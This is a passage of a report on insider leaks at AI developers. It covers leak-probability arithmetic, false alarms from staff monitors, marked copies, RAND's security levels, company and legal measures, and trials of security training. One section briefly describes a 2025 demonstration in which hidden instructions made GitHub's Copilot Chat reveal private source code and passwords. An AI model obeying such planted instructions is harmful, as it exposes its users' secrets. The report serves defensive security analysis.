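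Aschenbrenner's document is hard to classify by these questions. He shared it with three safety researchers who could improve a plan but had no power over OpenAI. By his account he disclosed little, though one line about dates is disputed. He wanted comments and was not reporting any wrongdoing, so he had no channel to exhaust and was not whistleblowing. The sharing does not look like vanity, argument or carelessness either. Whether it was well-meant disclosure or ordinary work depends on whether OpenAI forbade or tolerated it. His memo to the board was whistleblowing on any definition, because he used an internal route to warn people with authority over the company about a danger.

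The questions help classify a disclosure, but they cannot show why an employer dismissed the person who made it. A company can have a valid complaint about a document and still use it as a pretext to dismiss someone who wrote an unwelcome memo. The best evidence of OpenAI's motive would be how it treated other staff who sent similar documents to outsiders but had never criticised its security, and only OpenAI has those records.

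## Simple models: how many people know, and how many alarms are false

Nobody has counted how often staff at AI developers give secrets away, but arithmetic can show how the risk grows with the number of people who know a secret and why software that monitors staff tends to flag innocent people.

### How risk grows with the number of people

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance p of disclosing it to an outsider in a given year. Any one person keeps quiet all year with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all N keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disclosure is

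1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, each person's chance of disclosing something in a given year, is 0.1% (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is about 5% among 50 people, 39% among 500 and 86% among 2,000. About two of the 2,000 would talk each year, so a company that size can expect leaks even if almost everyone is discreet.

When few people know a secret, halving their number roughly halves the chance of a leak, from 9.5% for 100 people to 4.9% for 50. Halving a group of 2,000 only lowers it from 86% to 63%. The expected number of disclosures still falls by half, but when a secret fits in one sentence, the first disclosure causes most of the damage. A developer therefore gains most by keeping a short secret among a few dozen people from the start. For model weights, the relevant number is how many people can copy the file.

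The risk of disclosure grows with time as it does with the number of people. Fifty people who keep a secret for five years run the same risk as 250 people who keep it for one, about 22%. Staff who leave still remember what they learned, so if a team of 50 replaces ten members a year, 90 people know its secrets after four years.

The PHP embargo gives a rough check on the illustrative yearly p of 0.1%. If five people at each of the nearly 100 vendors had known for the full ten weeks, that rate would give about a 9% chance of a leak. Word did get out, which may have been bad luck, but people are probably much more likely to pass on urgent news about widely used software.

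When people pass a secret on, more people know it than the official list shows. Suppose everyone who learns the secret tells r other people on average. The first N people tell rN others, who tell r²N more, and the total approaches N/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. If 100 people know at first, the total is about 143 at r = 0.3 (100 + 30 + 9 and so on) and 200 at r = 0.5. If r reaches 1, the secret keeps spreading until there is no one left to tell. The Kronos merger tip spread from one analyst to at least ten people in nine days, which corresponds to an r of about 0.9, but regulators mostly hear about tips that travelled far, so r is probably lower for a typical tip.

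The extra 43 people are probably riskier than the first 100. They haven't promised to keep the information secret and, like the forum user who revealed the PHP flaws, may not know that it is secret.

### Grimes's estimate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that the people involved mostly try to keep the secret, that any leak by them exposes it, and that leaks are rare and independent. The chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ, the expected number of leaks a year, equals 1 − (1 − p)^N.

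Because φ cannot exceed one, Grimes's model gives even a secret shared by millions at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year. The simpler formula has no such minimum, but the two give almost the same answer when few people know the secret.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from how long it had lasted and how many people might have known. The result is about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM (up to 30,000 people over six years), nearly the same for Tuskegee (6,700 people over 25 years), and about 245 in a million for the FBI case (500 people over six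 years).

The choice of p changes the answer enormously.

| Yearly chance that one person discloses | 50 people | 500 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 1% | 12% | 39% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 1% (illustration) | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Grimes used the lowest figure for his main results. At that figure, the risk of a secret being exposed stays below 5% over five years only if no more than about 2,500 people know it, and over a century only if no more than 125 do.

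*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment a reader soon posted on the journal's website, pointed out that some of the curves fell over time. The curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out, which cannot fall. Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that works only for a constant one. For a group that starts at 5,000 people and halves every ten years, his curve peaked at 12% after 14 years and then dropped. The correct curve climbs to about 30% and levels off.

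Grimes accepted the point the same day. His *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His results for the moon landings and the other theories did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people. His later paper on the pandemic, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected formula and describes the process as memoryless, meaning that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to talk next year as someone who learned it yesterday.

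The correction did not improve the weakest part of the model, which is p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork, because Grimes counted the NSA's entire workforce as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes p too high. Hagen also finds the three cases too different to share a single rate. Robbins made a similar point about the more than fiftyfold gap between the estimates in the thread that nmrqip started.

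Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to get a low p. This suits his purpose, since a conspiracy that would fail even with very discreet members would also fail with ordinary ones. But his lowest figure is a bad guide for an AI developer, because relying on it would mean planning for the best case.

Grimes's p is also a poor measure of casual disclosure. His definition of a leak includes accidents, but his data contain only successful whistleblowing. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the three secrets in his data, were all trying to stop something they thought was wrong. A boast to a friend who tells nobody would never enter such data. Hagen notes that nobody knows how many secrets people tell friends, lovers and relatives, because those secrets may go no further or may spread a little without becoming public.

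### Why p is unknown at AI developers

To calculate p, a company would need to know how many people hold each secret and how many of them told someone. It may have a rough idea of the first number, but it learns of very few disclosures. It would also have to decide whether telling a husband counts the same as telling a competitor. And p would differ between secrets, since an engineer who would hint at a model's release date might never mention a dangerous capability finding.

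People do not leak independently either. Colleagues go to the same parties, copy one another's habits and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose a company of 2,000 is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which nobody talks, or a careless one, in which each person has a 0.2% chance of talking in a year. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disclosure is about 49%, not 86%. The expected number of disclosures is still two a year, but that is an average of none in a careful culture and four in a careless one. The formula therefore overstates the chance of any leak and understates how many leaks a careless company should expect.

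One disclosure can also prompt another, as the anonymous post about PHP probably prompted watchTowr's confirmation. This does not change the chance of the first leak, but one leak can do more harm than the model predicts.

### Why most alarms are false

Because leakers are rare, even an accurate monitor can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 staff will leak something, and a monitor catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 4 or 5 leakers and about 50 innocent people, so only about one flag in twelve is right. If it starts afresh every month and makes new mistakes each time, it produces about 600 false flags a year.

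At a much lower error rate of 0.01%, the monitor would wrongly flag about one person every two years, and nine flags in ten would be right. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that reaches this range by comparing what people open with what their colleagues normally use. The paper notes that even a 0.1% error rate on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts. Keeping false alarms this rare means the system misses most culprits. When limited to ten investigations a day, it found 3 or 4 of 15 volunteers posing as rogue insiders.

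Two monitors with the same accuracy score can have very different false-alarm rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models as insider-threat monitors on synthetic company data. Two of the models scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines the share of threats a monitor finds with the share of its accusations that are right. But one wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary activity and the other 81.3%. Among 5,000 innocent employees, those rates would produce 105 and 4,065 false flags.

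Waiting for more evidence reduces false accusations, but by less than it may seem. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models a company that plants decoy files and accuses anyone who touches them two or three times. Innocent staff sometimes open a decoy by accident. If each does so once every ten years on average, about 476 of 5,000 will touch a decoy at least once in a year, but only about 23 will do so at least twice. Over two years, about 88 will. Doubling the number of decoys has much the same effect. In the paper's results, a stricter threshold can lose its advantage once the company adds enough decoys, or watches for long enough, to keep catching the same share of malicious insiders.

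Casual disclosure should be easier to detect than spying because it is probably much more common. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for US government staff, calculates that if 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, at least 95% of those who fail the test are innocent, even if the test is more accurate than real ones. The review also judges that unauthorised disclosure, including "pillow talk", is probably far more common than espionage. If 250 of the 5,000 staff would tell a partner something secret, the monitor that catches 90% would flag 225 of them and fewer than 50 others.

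No monitor is likely to catch 90% of such people, however, because they do nothing unusual at work. Kantchelian and colleagues say their system cannot detect the misuse of files directly relevant to a person's own job. The engineer who talked about training data at a party had good reason to open the files she described and no reason to touch a decoy. If a monitor flags people like her as often as everyone else, its flags don't help predict who will talk. Teixeira is an exception, because he read intelligence that had nothing to do with his job.

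False alarms also harm the company. The National Research Council warns that staff who fear a false accusation may become anxious and less productive, that good recruits may stay away, and that managers who trust a weak test may relax other precautions. An AI developer that investigated 50 innocent researchers to find 4 or 5 leakers would risk all three.

### Marked copies and planted falsehoods

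A marked copy, or "canary trap", can help identify a leaker. The company gives each reader a slightly different version of a document. If one sentence can say either "large" or "big", there are two versions. Each further two-way change doubles the number, so ten changes give 1,024 versions. When the text appears in public, the company checks whose version it matches.

The Intercept (2022) reports Elon Musk's claim that Tesla identified a leaker in 2008 by varying whether one or two spaces separated the sentences in each employee's copy of an email. Nine sentences would have allowed 512 versions, enough to give each of Tesla's staff, then fewer than 400, a different one. Other accounts say the company found the leaker through printer logs or fingerprints. In a later attempt, Musk reportedly varied the wording, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. The plan failed when Tesla's top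 lawyer forwarded his copy to everyone, which gave staff a version they could safely leak.

The method works best when someone copies a whole file. The Canadian province of Alberta puts a few invented names in each copy of its voter list. A court heard that investigators had traced a list in a searchable public database to the copy given to one political party, according to a CBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*. Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) says staff now also check petitions for the invented names, since an invented voter's signature must be fake. An AI developer could mark evaluation datasets and reports the same way.

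A short disclosure contains too few marks to identify a single copy. If a leaked sentence contains three of the ten changes, 128 of the 1,024 copies match it. Retyping removes marks in the spacing, and a reader who compares two copies can see where the wording differs. Paraphrase removes nearly all of the marks, and an engineer who explains an idea aloud does not reproduce them at all. Even when a match identifies the copy, it does not identify the leaker, because someone other than the recipient may have photographed it on a desk.

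A planted falsehood can identify a leaker even if the leaker paraphrases it. A manager can tell one suspect about a feature that does not exist and wait for it to appear in the press. Telling 1,024 people apart this way would take ten statements, each given in a true version to half of the staff and a false version to the other half, so the average employee would have to believe about five lies. In a research company, people would act on those lies. A team might spend weeks and costly computing power following up an invented result, and a false safety finding could influence the decision to release a model.

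The lies would also damage trust once colleagues compared notes, because employees would have to wonder whether the next warning from management was real. Nobody seems to have measured this damage directly, and the council's concerns about morale are the nearest evidence. Whistleblowers would be at particular risk. An employee who reported a planted danger to a regulator in good faith would lose anonymity and credibility, and the regulator might take the next true report less seriously.

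## What experts recommend and what developers have adopted

A short secret is safer when fewer people know it, but a company still has to decide who those people are and what they may tell everyone else. RAND has published two detailed plans for doing this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the files that make up a model, and in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the same approach to algorithmic insights. Both plans have five levels. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below and describes an attacker that a company at that level could probably keep out.

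| Level | Attacker | Added protection for weights | Added protection against talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Encryption, limited and logged access | Confidentiality agreements that name insights |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Storage only on servers | Need-to-know sharing, training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | A few central stores, capped output, several approvers for a copy | Named compartments, behavioural monitoring |
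| 4 | 100 people with a year and $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware | Review of publications and posts, travel approval, soundproof rooms |
| 5 | 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion | A network with no outside connection | No discussion outside approved secure places |

RAND ranks attackers by money and skill, which suits espionage better than casual disclosure. A stranger who hears confidential information at a party has spent nothing and may not be an attacker. RAND accepts that much insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, but it covers them under separate headings such as exposed passwords and wrong settings. The level RAND assigns to a measure therefore reflects how strong an opponent it thinks would justify the measure, not how much casual disclosure the measure would prevent.

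### Keeping weights where they are

The plan for protecting weights relies on the file being large and on few jobs requiring anyone to read all of it. From level 2, the company either blocks copies outside its approved servers or regularly searches its network for them. This addresses the case of an engineer who wants a copy on her laptop for the weekend. But RAND does not include insiders among the threats that level 2 is meant to stop, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

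Level 3 is the first level designed with insiders in mind. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. They work with the weights through software that limits what comes out, and RAND describes three versions. In the first, the security team approves particular functions, such as one that accepts text and returns text. In the second, researchers run any code they like, but the system caps the total data that leaves. In the third, there is no cap, but researchers work on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

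At one of RAND's example caps, 400 kilobytes an hour or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years. RAND also suggests a more generous allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would then need 83 years to copy the model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. These figures overstate the protection, because a compressed copy of a model works almost as well as the original, and RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they appear. At a tenth of the size, one boastful or careless person would still need about eight years. The allowance is weak only against a conspiracy or an attacker who has taken over many accounts.

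Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copy of the full weights, for example when setting up a new data centre. RAND would let only about 20 people make copies. Two people must also approve any change to sensitive code. A second approver probably helps against casual disclosure mainly by adding delay, since someone acting on enthusiasm has to explain the idea to a colleague first.

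RAND also recommends that companies enforce rules through software instead of relying on staff to remember them. Its example is the millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, that people sent to Mali's .ml domain by mistake. Training would not have eliminated that typing error, but a mail system that refused unfamiliar addresses could have caught it.

These measures protect the file but do much less to control who uses the model, so they would not have stopped the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos.

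RAND based the plan on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts disagreed about the measures that matter most for this risk. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. Some considered output caps extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. RAND found more agreement about which measures belonged at each security level than about which were most important.

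### The ratings behind the advice on talk

For the 2026 study, 20 specialists rated the ways someone might obtain an insight. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten sent in worksheets. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. The final list has 44 routes, 38 from the earlier work on weights and six new ones. Two of the new routes, elicitation and former employees, depend on what people know and can say. A third is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person.

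The specialists gave human intelligence the highest priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that staff who let information slip in casual conversation, conference presentations or social life are major risks "that technical controls alone cannot address". They also found that even the weakest attackers could use some routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

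Experts judged, yes or no, whether a class of attacker could use each route, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score means that most of the experts thought a route would work, not that anyone uses it often. The appendix that the report cites for the full scores does not contain them. Three participants were listed as experts in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel knew more about how spies elicit information than about how AI researchers talk to one another.

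In a 2016 experiment on shoulder surfing, the Ponemon Institute sent testers into 46 companies in eight countries to see what they could read on screens and desks. They captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Ordinary offices evidently expose a lot of sensitive information to anyone who walks through, though a visiting friend, unlike the testers, usually isn't looking for it.

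### From need-to-know to compartments

Level 2 relies on managers to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to give a reason. Staff learn in training that people may be trying to get secrets out of them. The company forbids sending insights by text message, personal email or unapproved chat apps, and it reminds people who leave that their confidentiality agreements still apply. It gives staff a protected way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders.

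These measures cost little, and the reminders may be the most useful, since researchers often do not know which details are secret. But they all depend on individual judgement. Teixeira's unit also had a need-to-know rule, but some members believed that a login was all the permission they needed.

At Level 3, a list rather than individual judgement determines who is admitted to each compartment. Each compartment also has its own confidentiality agreement and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. Software enforces the list and records information that moves between compartments. Staff lock away notebooks and do not leave secret work on whiteboards. The company also screens new staff for sensitive jobs, randomly checks how people handle documents, and uses software that learns each person's normal behaviour and reports departures from it.

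Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. One of its teams has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr Chen, on another team that selects training data, needs to know how the saving depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What she could then tell a friend |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
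| 1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's files, and the system logs it | The whole recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader sends a summary | How the saving varies with the data |
| 3 | A member of the recipe's compartment writes a summary without its techniques, and the transfer raises an alert | How the saving varies with the data |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark | The same, with a written copy traceable to her |
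| 5 | An intermediary passes on her request, and she does not know who works on the recipe | The same, without knowing whom to ask for more |

Most of the protection against casual talk comes at level 2, when she stops receiving the recipe. The higher levels mainly make it harder for a spy or a determined insider to collect the rest. No level stops the people who invented the recipe from talking about it. These people, including the engineer at the party, know all of it and are probably the proudest of it.

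Behavioural monitoring adds little against people who talk about their own work, though it could have helped with Teixeira. RAND's 2024 plan cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports making reporting easy, but the figure covers only people who were caught.

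### Level 4 and private life

At level 4, the rules also cover what staff do outside work. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Staff need approval for foreign travel, especially to places where someone might try to recruit them, and those who hold the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Staff may work remotely only from approved locations and may discuss extremely sensitive insights only in soundproof rooms. The company may also plant false or altered details to trace leaks.

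Review before publication helps people who misjudge what is secret. Benjamin De Kraker thought his ranking of AI models was a harmless opinion, and a reviewer at xAI could have told him before he posted it that the company disagreed. But someone in the middle of an online argument is unlikely to submit a reply for approval and wait a day, and nobody can approve an unscripted podcast answer in advance. Slow or overly strict review also gives staff a reason to post under other names, where nobody can advise them.

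The travel rules also address casual disclosure only indirectly. They are meant to counter spies who recruit people abroad, whereas most of the friends an AI researcher might show off to probably live nearby. Conferences are the exception, where briefing researchers on what has already been published may help more than a ban.

At level 4, the company also combines door records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications to look for insiders who pose a risk, which could work against whistleblowing. A tester who contacts a regulator about a dangerous result might look much like one who is preparing to sell it. RAND's level 2 reporting channel stays in place, but the plan does not explain how to keep the surveillance team from identifying the people who use it. A company could address this by denying that team access to the reports and excluding contacts with regulators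 from the team's searches.

### The cost to research

The specialists agreed about the first two levels and the need for compartments, but split over measures that would slow research or change a company's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was serious and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company.

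Opinions also differed by professional background. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it had seen.

Nobody has measured how much compartments slow AI research, so judgments about the slowdown are also based on opinion. Dr Chen's case suggests how it could happen. She gets an answer to her question, but if she had read the full recipe, she might have noticed a step that would also improve her own team's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this difficulty at level 5, where people in the most sensitive compartments may not belong to any others. They note that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

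The loss from a leak also depends on how long the secret matters. If rivals are likely to rediscover a technique within weeks, a compartment may do more harm than the leak. A finding that helps someone make a weapon stays dangerous even if rivals rediscover it, and few colleagues need it for their own work. It is therefore a much better candidate for a small, strict compartment than most training methods.

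### AI assistants that know too much

Companies give AI assistants wide access to their code and documents because it improves the answers. An employee outside a compartment can then ask an innocent question and receive part of a secret in the reply. The assistant might have found the information by searching restricted files or learned it in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern.

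Their examples are demonstrations by researchers, not leaks at AI developers. In one, a deliberate attack from 2025, hidden instructions made GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from private projects. An accidental leak of this kind would leave less trace, because neither the person asking nor the secret's owners would know that anything had gone wrong.

An assistant that answers questions about a compartmented technique could undo much of what the compartment achieves. If 50 people are on the list and the assistant will answer questions from all 2,000 employees, the number of people who could leak the technique is closer to 2,000. The added employees would also be worse at keeping the secret, because they have signed no agreement for that compartment and do not know its codeword, and the assistant may present the technique to them as ordinary advice. An engineer who repeats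 it to a friend may think she is passing on common knowledge.

The plan for insights restricts training on secret material from level 2 onward and, at level 4, forbids assistants that send code to outside companies. The level 4 rule would prevent the kind of exposure that worried Samsung, but an internal assistant could still carry secrets between teams. To prevent that, the assistant needs to search only files that the person asking is allowed to open, and a model trained on a compartment's documents needs to be as restricted as the documents. The first requirement is much easier to meet, since a company can change who may open a file but cannot easily remove a fact from a model.

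### What developers have adopted

In October 2023, before the first international summit on AI safety, OpenAI said it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights. It shared those weights only with Microsoft and gave other customers access through its own servers, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The logic is the same as that of RAND's central storage, but OpenAI did not say in the statement how many of its staff could reach the files.

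OpenAI has also restricted information about sensitive projects to groups known as "tents", the Financial Times reported in July 2025. While the company was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

The tent gave staff a simple test before they spoke, which the engineer at the party lacked. It did not keep the project's existence secret, because Reuters reported the codename in July 2024, two months before the release. In August, Sam Altman posted a photograph of strawberries that many followers took as a hint. A chief executive is entitled to decide what his company reveals, but staff who see hints rewarded with attention will find it harder to believe that hinting is wrong.

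Anthropic's safety policy ties security to what a model can do. In May 2025 the company applied its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. These limits are the output cap that RAND's experts argued about, and Anthropic called its version preliminary.

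That month Anthropic also narrowed the range of people the third level is meant to stop. The policy still covered ordinary employees but left out sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request more access. This is a large exception for malicious theft, since those people are best placed to steal. It matters less for casual disclosure, because two-person approval and output limits work on careless people even if the policy doesn't cover determined ones.

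Google DeepMind took its security levels directly from RAND. Its 2025 framework recommended level 2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and level 3 or higher for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These were recommended minimums for the whole industry, not a description of Google DeepMind's own defences. Because RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, a company could follow the recommendation for a model that helps people make weapons without planning for an employee leaking it. The EU's code of practice, which Google has signed, sets a higher standard.

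Practice may also lag behind these documents. In *Security*, a talk on model weights that the safety research organisation FAR.AI published after RAND's 2024 plan, the speaker said researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. The speaker named no company and expected the habit to fade. If the claim about laptops was accurate, some developers had not reached RAND's second level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the basic measures in place, but they did not inspect any of the companies.

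Anthropic's exposures in 2026 fit the priorities in its policy. Outsiders obtained draft announcements and source code and used a restricted model, but no one has reported that they obtained its weights. That may be because the controls worked or because nobody came close to testing them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to adequately protect their most capable general-purpose models against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

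Companies that follow the code must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They keep a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, and limit and monitor access to them. They also run background checks on staff and contractors who could reach the weights, and train people to recognise and report insider threats. If someone takes the weights, the company is supposed to tell the EU's AI Office within five days.

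California's SB 53 is less specific. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from being changed or transferred "by internal or external parties" without permission. The developer chooses the measures but can be fined for not following its own framework. It has to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a leak like LLaMA's would probably not count.

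Both sets of rules concentrate on weights, the asset that staff are least able to give away in conversation. If an engineer described an entire training method at a party, her employer could still be complying with the code's weight-protection measures and SB 53's security requirement. This focus may be sensible, because a government has a stronger interest in keeping a dangerous model away from criminals than in protecting a company's lead over its rivals, and a legal duty to control what researchers say would be intrusive. The argument is weaker for dangerous capability findings and the questions in a biology test, since leaking them can harm the public directly. Protecting those from casual disclosure depends mainly on each company's own rules and on whether its staff follow them.

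## Trials of countermeasures

Researchers have tested several ways of getting staff to follow rules about secrets. Most of the trials concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal a password or plant harmful software. Phishing is easy to study because a company can send its staff thousands of fake messages and count who clicks. Companies can't count remarks at a party this way, so an AI developer has to judge most measures by how well they change related behaviour.

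### Security training

The most careful trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed how 19,789 staff responded to a fake phishing email each month for eight months in 2023. The medical centre had randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups saw advice about phishing as soon as they clicked on a bad link. The advice differed between these groups in how specific and interactive it was. The control group saw only an error message.

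On average, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a notice about vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation notice. After eight months, 56% of staff had clicked on at least one email.

The effect was small partly because few people learned anything. In a typical exercise only one person in ten clicked, so the other nine saw no advice, and more than half of the visits to the advice page lasted under ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

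The medical centre also requires staff to take a security course every year. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. This comparison can only detect a benefit that fades, because a lasting one would appear equally in both groups. Ho and colleagues reasonably concluded that the course does little, since earlier studies found that people forget such lessons within months. However, they had no group that had never taken the course.

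Two trials by researchers at ETH Zurich help explain what phishing training does. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that showing people advice after they clicked on a simulated phishing email could make them more likely to fall for later ones. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then separated the effect of the advice from that of the reminder that comes with it, in a trial that sent three fake emails over six weeks to each of 4,554 employees of a Swiss company.

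Some employees who entered their login details on the fake website saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group got neither. Among people who fell for at least one email, about 24% of the control group fell for two, compared with 21% of those who saw the training page and 14% of those who got the warning. Ten people in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with one and two in the other groups. These numbers are small, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

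Since a bare warning worked at least as well as a page of advice, Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content. Interviews showed that the training page also made some employees feel safer than they were, because they thought it meant the IT department had stopped a real attack.

### What a click can show about a conversation

Most people who click on a phishing link would not have clicked if they had known what it was. The engineer who corrected a stranger at a party knew he was an outsider and told him anyway, so training her to spot impostors would not have helped. Elicitation is closer to phishing because someone is pretending, but a spy's question may lack the clues that a fake email usually contains, such as an odd address.

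Some of the findings probably carry over. People skim advice they did not ask for, reminders wear off, and most people eventually slip given enough opportunities, so an annual video about careless talk is unlikely to achieve much.

One kind of training may work better than the phishing trials suggest. Even the Swiss employees who fell for the most emails said they learned nothing new from the advice. Researchers at an AI developer often don't know what they may discuss outside the company, so a one-page list for their team might help more than phishing advice. This is a guess, because such a list hasn't been tried.

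The closest test of careless disclosure comes from a German energy trading company. *Changing information security behaviour* describes an experiment in which 88 employees took one of three versions of a class on security rules. The first taught only the rules, the second also covered the penalties for breaking them, and the third also covered the harm that attacks could do. The company later sent everyone a targeted phishing email. Among employees taught only the rules, 40% fell for it, compared with 28% of those taught about harm and 19% of those taught about penalties.

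Staff also checked whether people had left confidential papers within reach on their desks. At the first check, a third of the people who had heard about penalties had done so, compared with a sixth of the others. The groups differed less at the second check, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The phishing result is also fragile, since it compares 6 of 31 people with 10 of 25.

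The researchers argue that judging an email takes a conscious decision, whereas leaving papers out is a habit that a single class does not change. Talking about work over dinner is also a habit. People who had heard about penalties stated a firmer intention to follow the rules, but their desks were no tidier, so a company should not rely on surveys of intentions. Frequent reminders may work better. In an experiment at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, they made staff more likely to lock their screens, and the effects of the measures tested lasted up to two months.

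### Prompts before sending or posting

A prompt can reach people at the moment of disclosure, when they may have forgotten a class they took months earlier. Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014), in *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook*, tested two prompts on 28 Facebook users for six weeks. One showed the writer pictures of people who could see the post. The other delayed the post for a few seconds so the writer could cancel it. The audience reminders prevented some unintended disclosures without bothering users much, while users found the delay both helpful and annoying.

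The trial's sample was small and the posts were personal, but the prompts also suit arguments on forums. A delay of a few seconds would have given a War Thunder player time to remember that the Official Secrets Act applied, and seeing the faces of strangers who could read the post might have had the same effect. However, an employer cannot install prompts on its staff's own phones or on other people's forums.

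*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in AI chatbots. For two weeks, 45 frequent users had a browser tool that flagged problems in their conversations, including private information and passwords. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change.

The tool was not designed to stop leaks and would be poorly suited to it. It flags a problem after the chatbot has replied, when any code the user pasted has already left the company. By default it also sends the conversation to a second provider's model for checking, which would expose the code again. To prevent a case like Samsung's, the tool would have to check the message on the company's own computers and warn the user before the message is sent.

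People also stop noticing warnings that appear too often. If a mail system asks for confirmation before every external message, staff will soon click "yes" out of habit. Warnings will be rare and usually justified if they appear only when someone is about to send a file from a named compartment to a person who isn't on that compartment's list.

### Punishment and monitoring

Kim, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*, sent employees fake phishing emails in a field experiment and found that those punished for falling for one did not fall for another. Trained employees also did much better than untrained ones, a more favourable result for training than at UC San Diego Health. Employees in higher positions were more likely to be fooled, whatever treatment they had received. Hess thought junior staff were the most likely to leak out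 of vanity, but a company that concentrated on them would miss the people who know the most.

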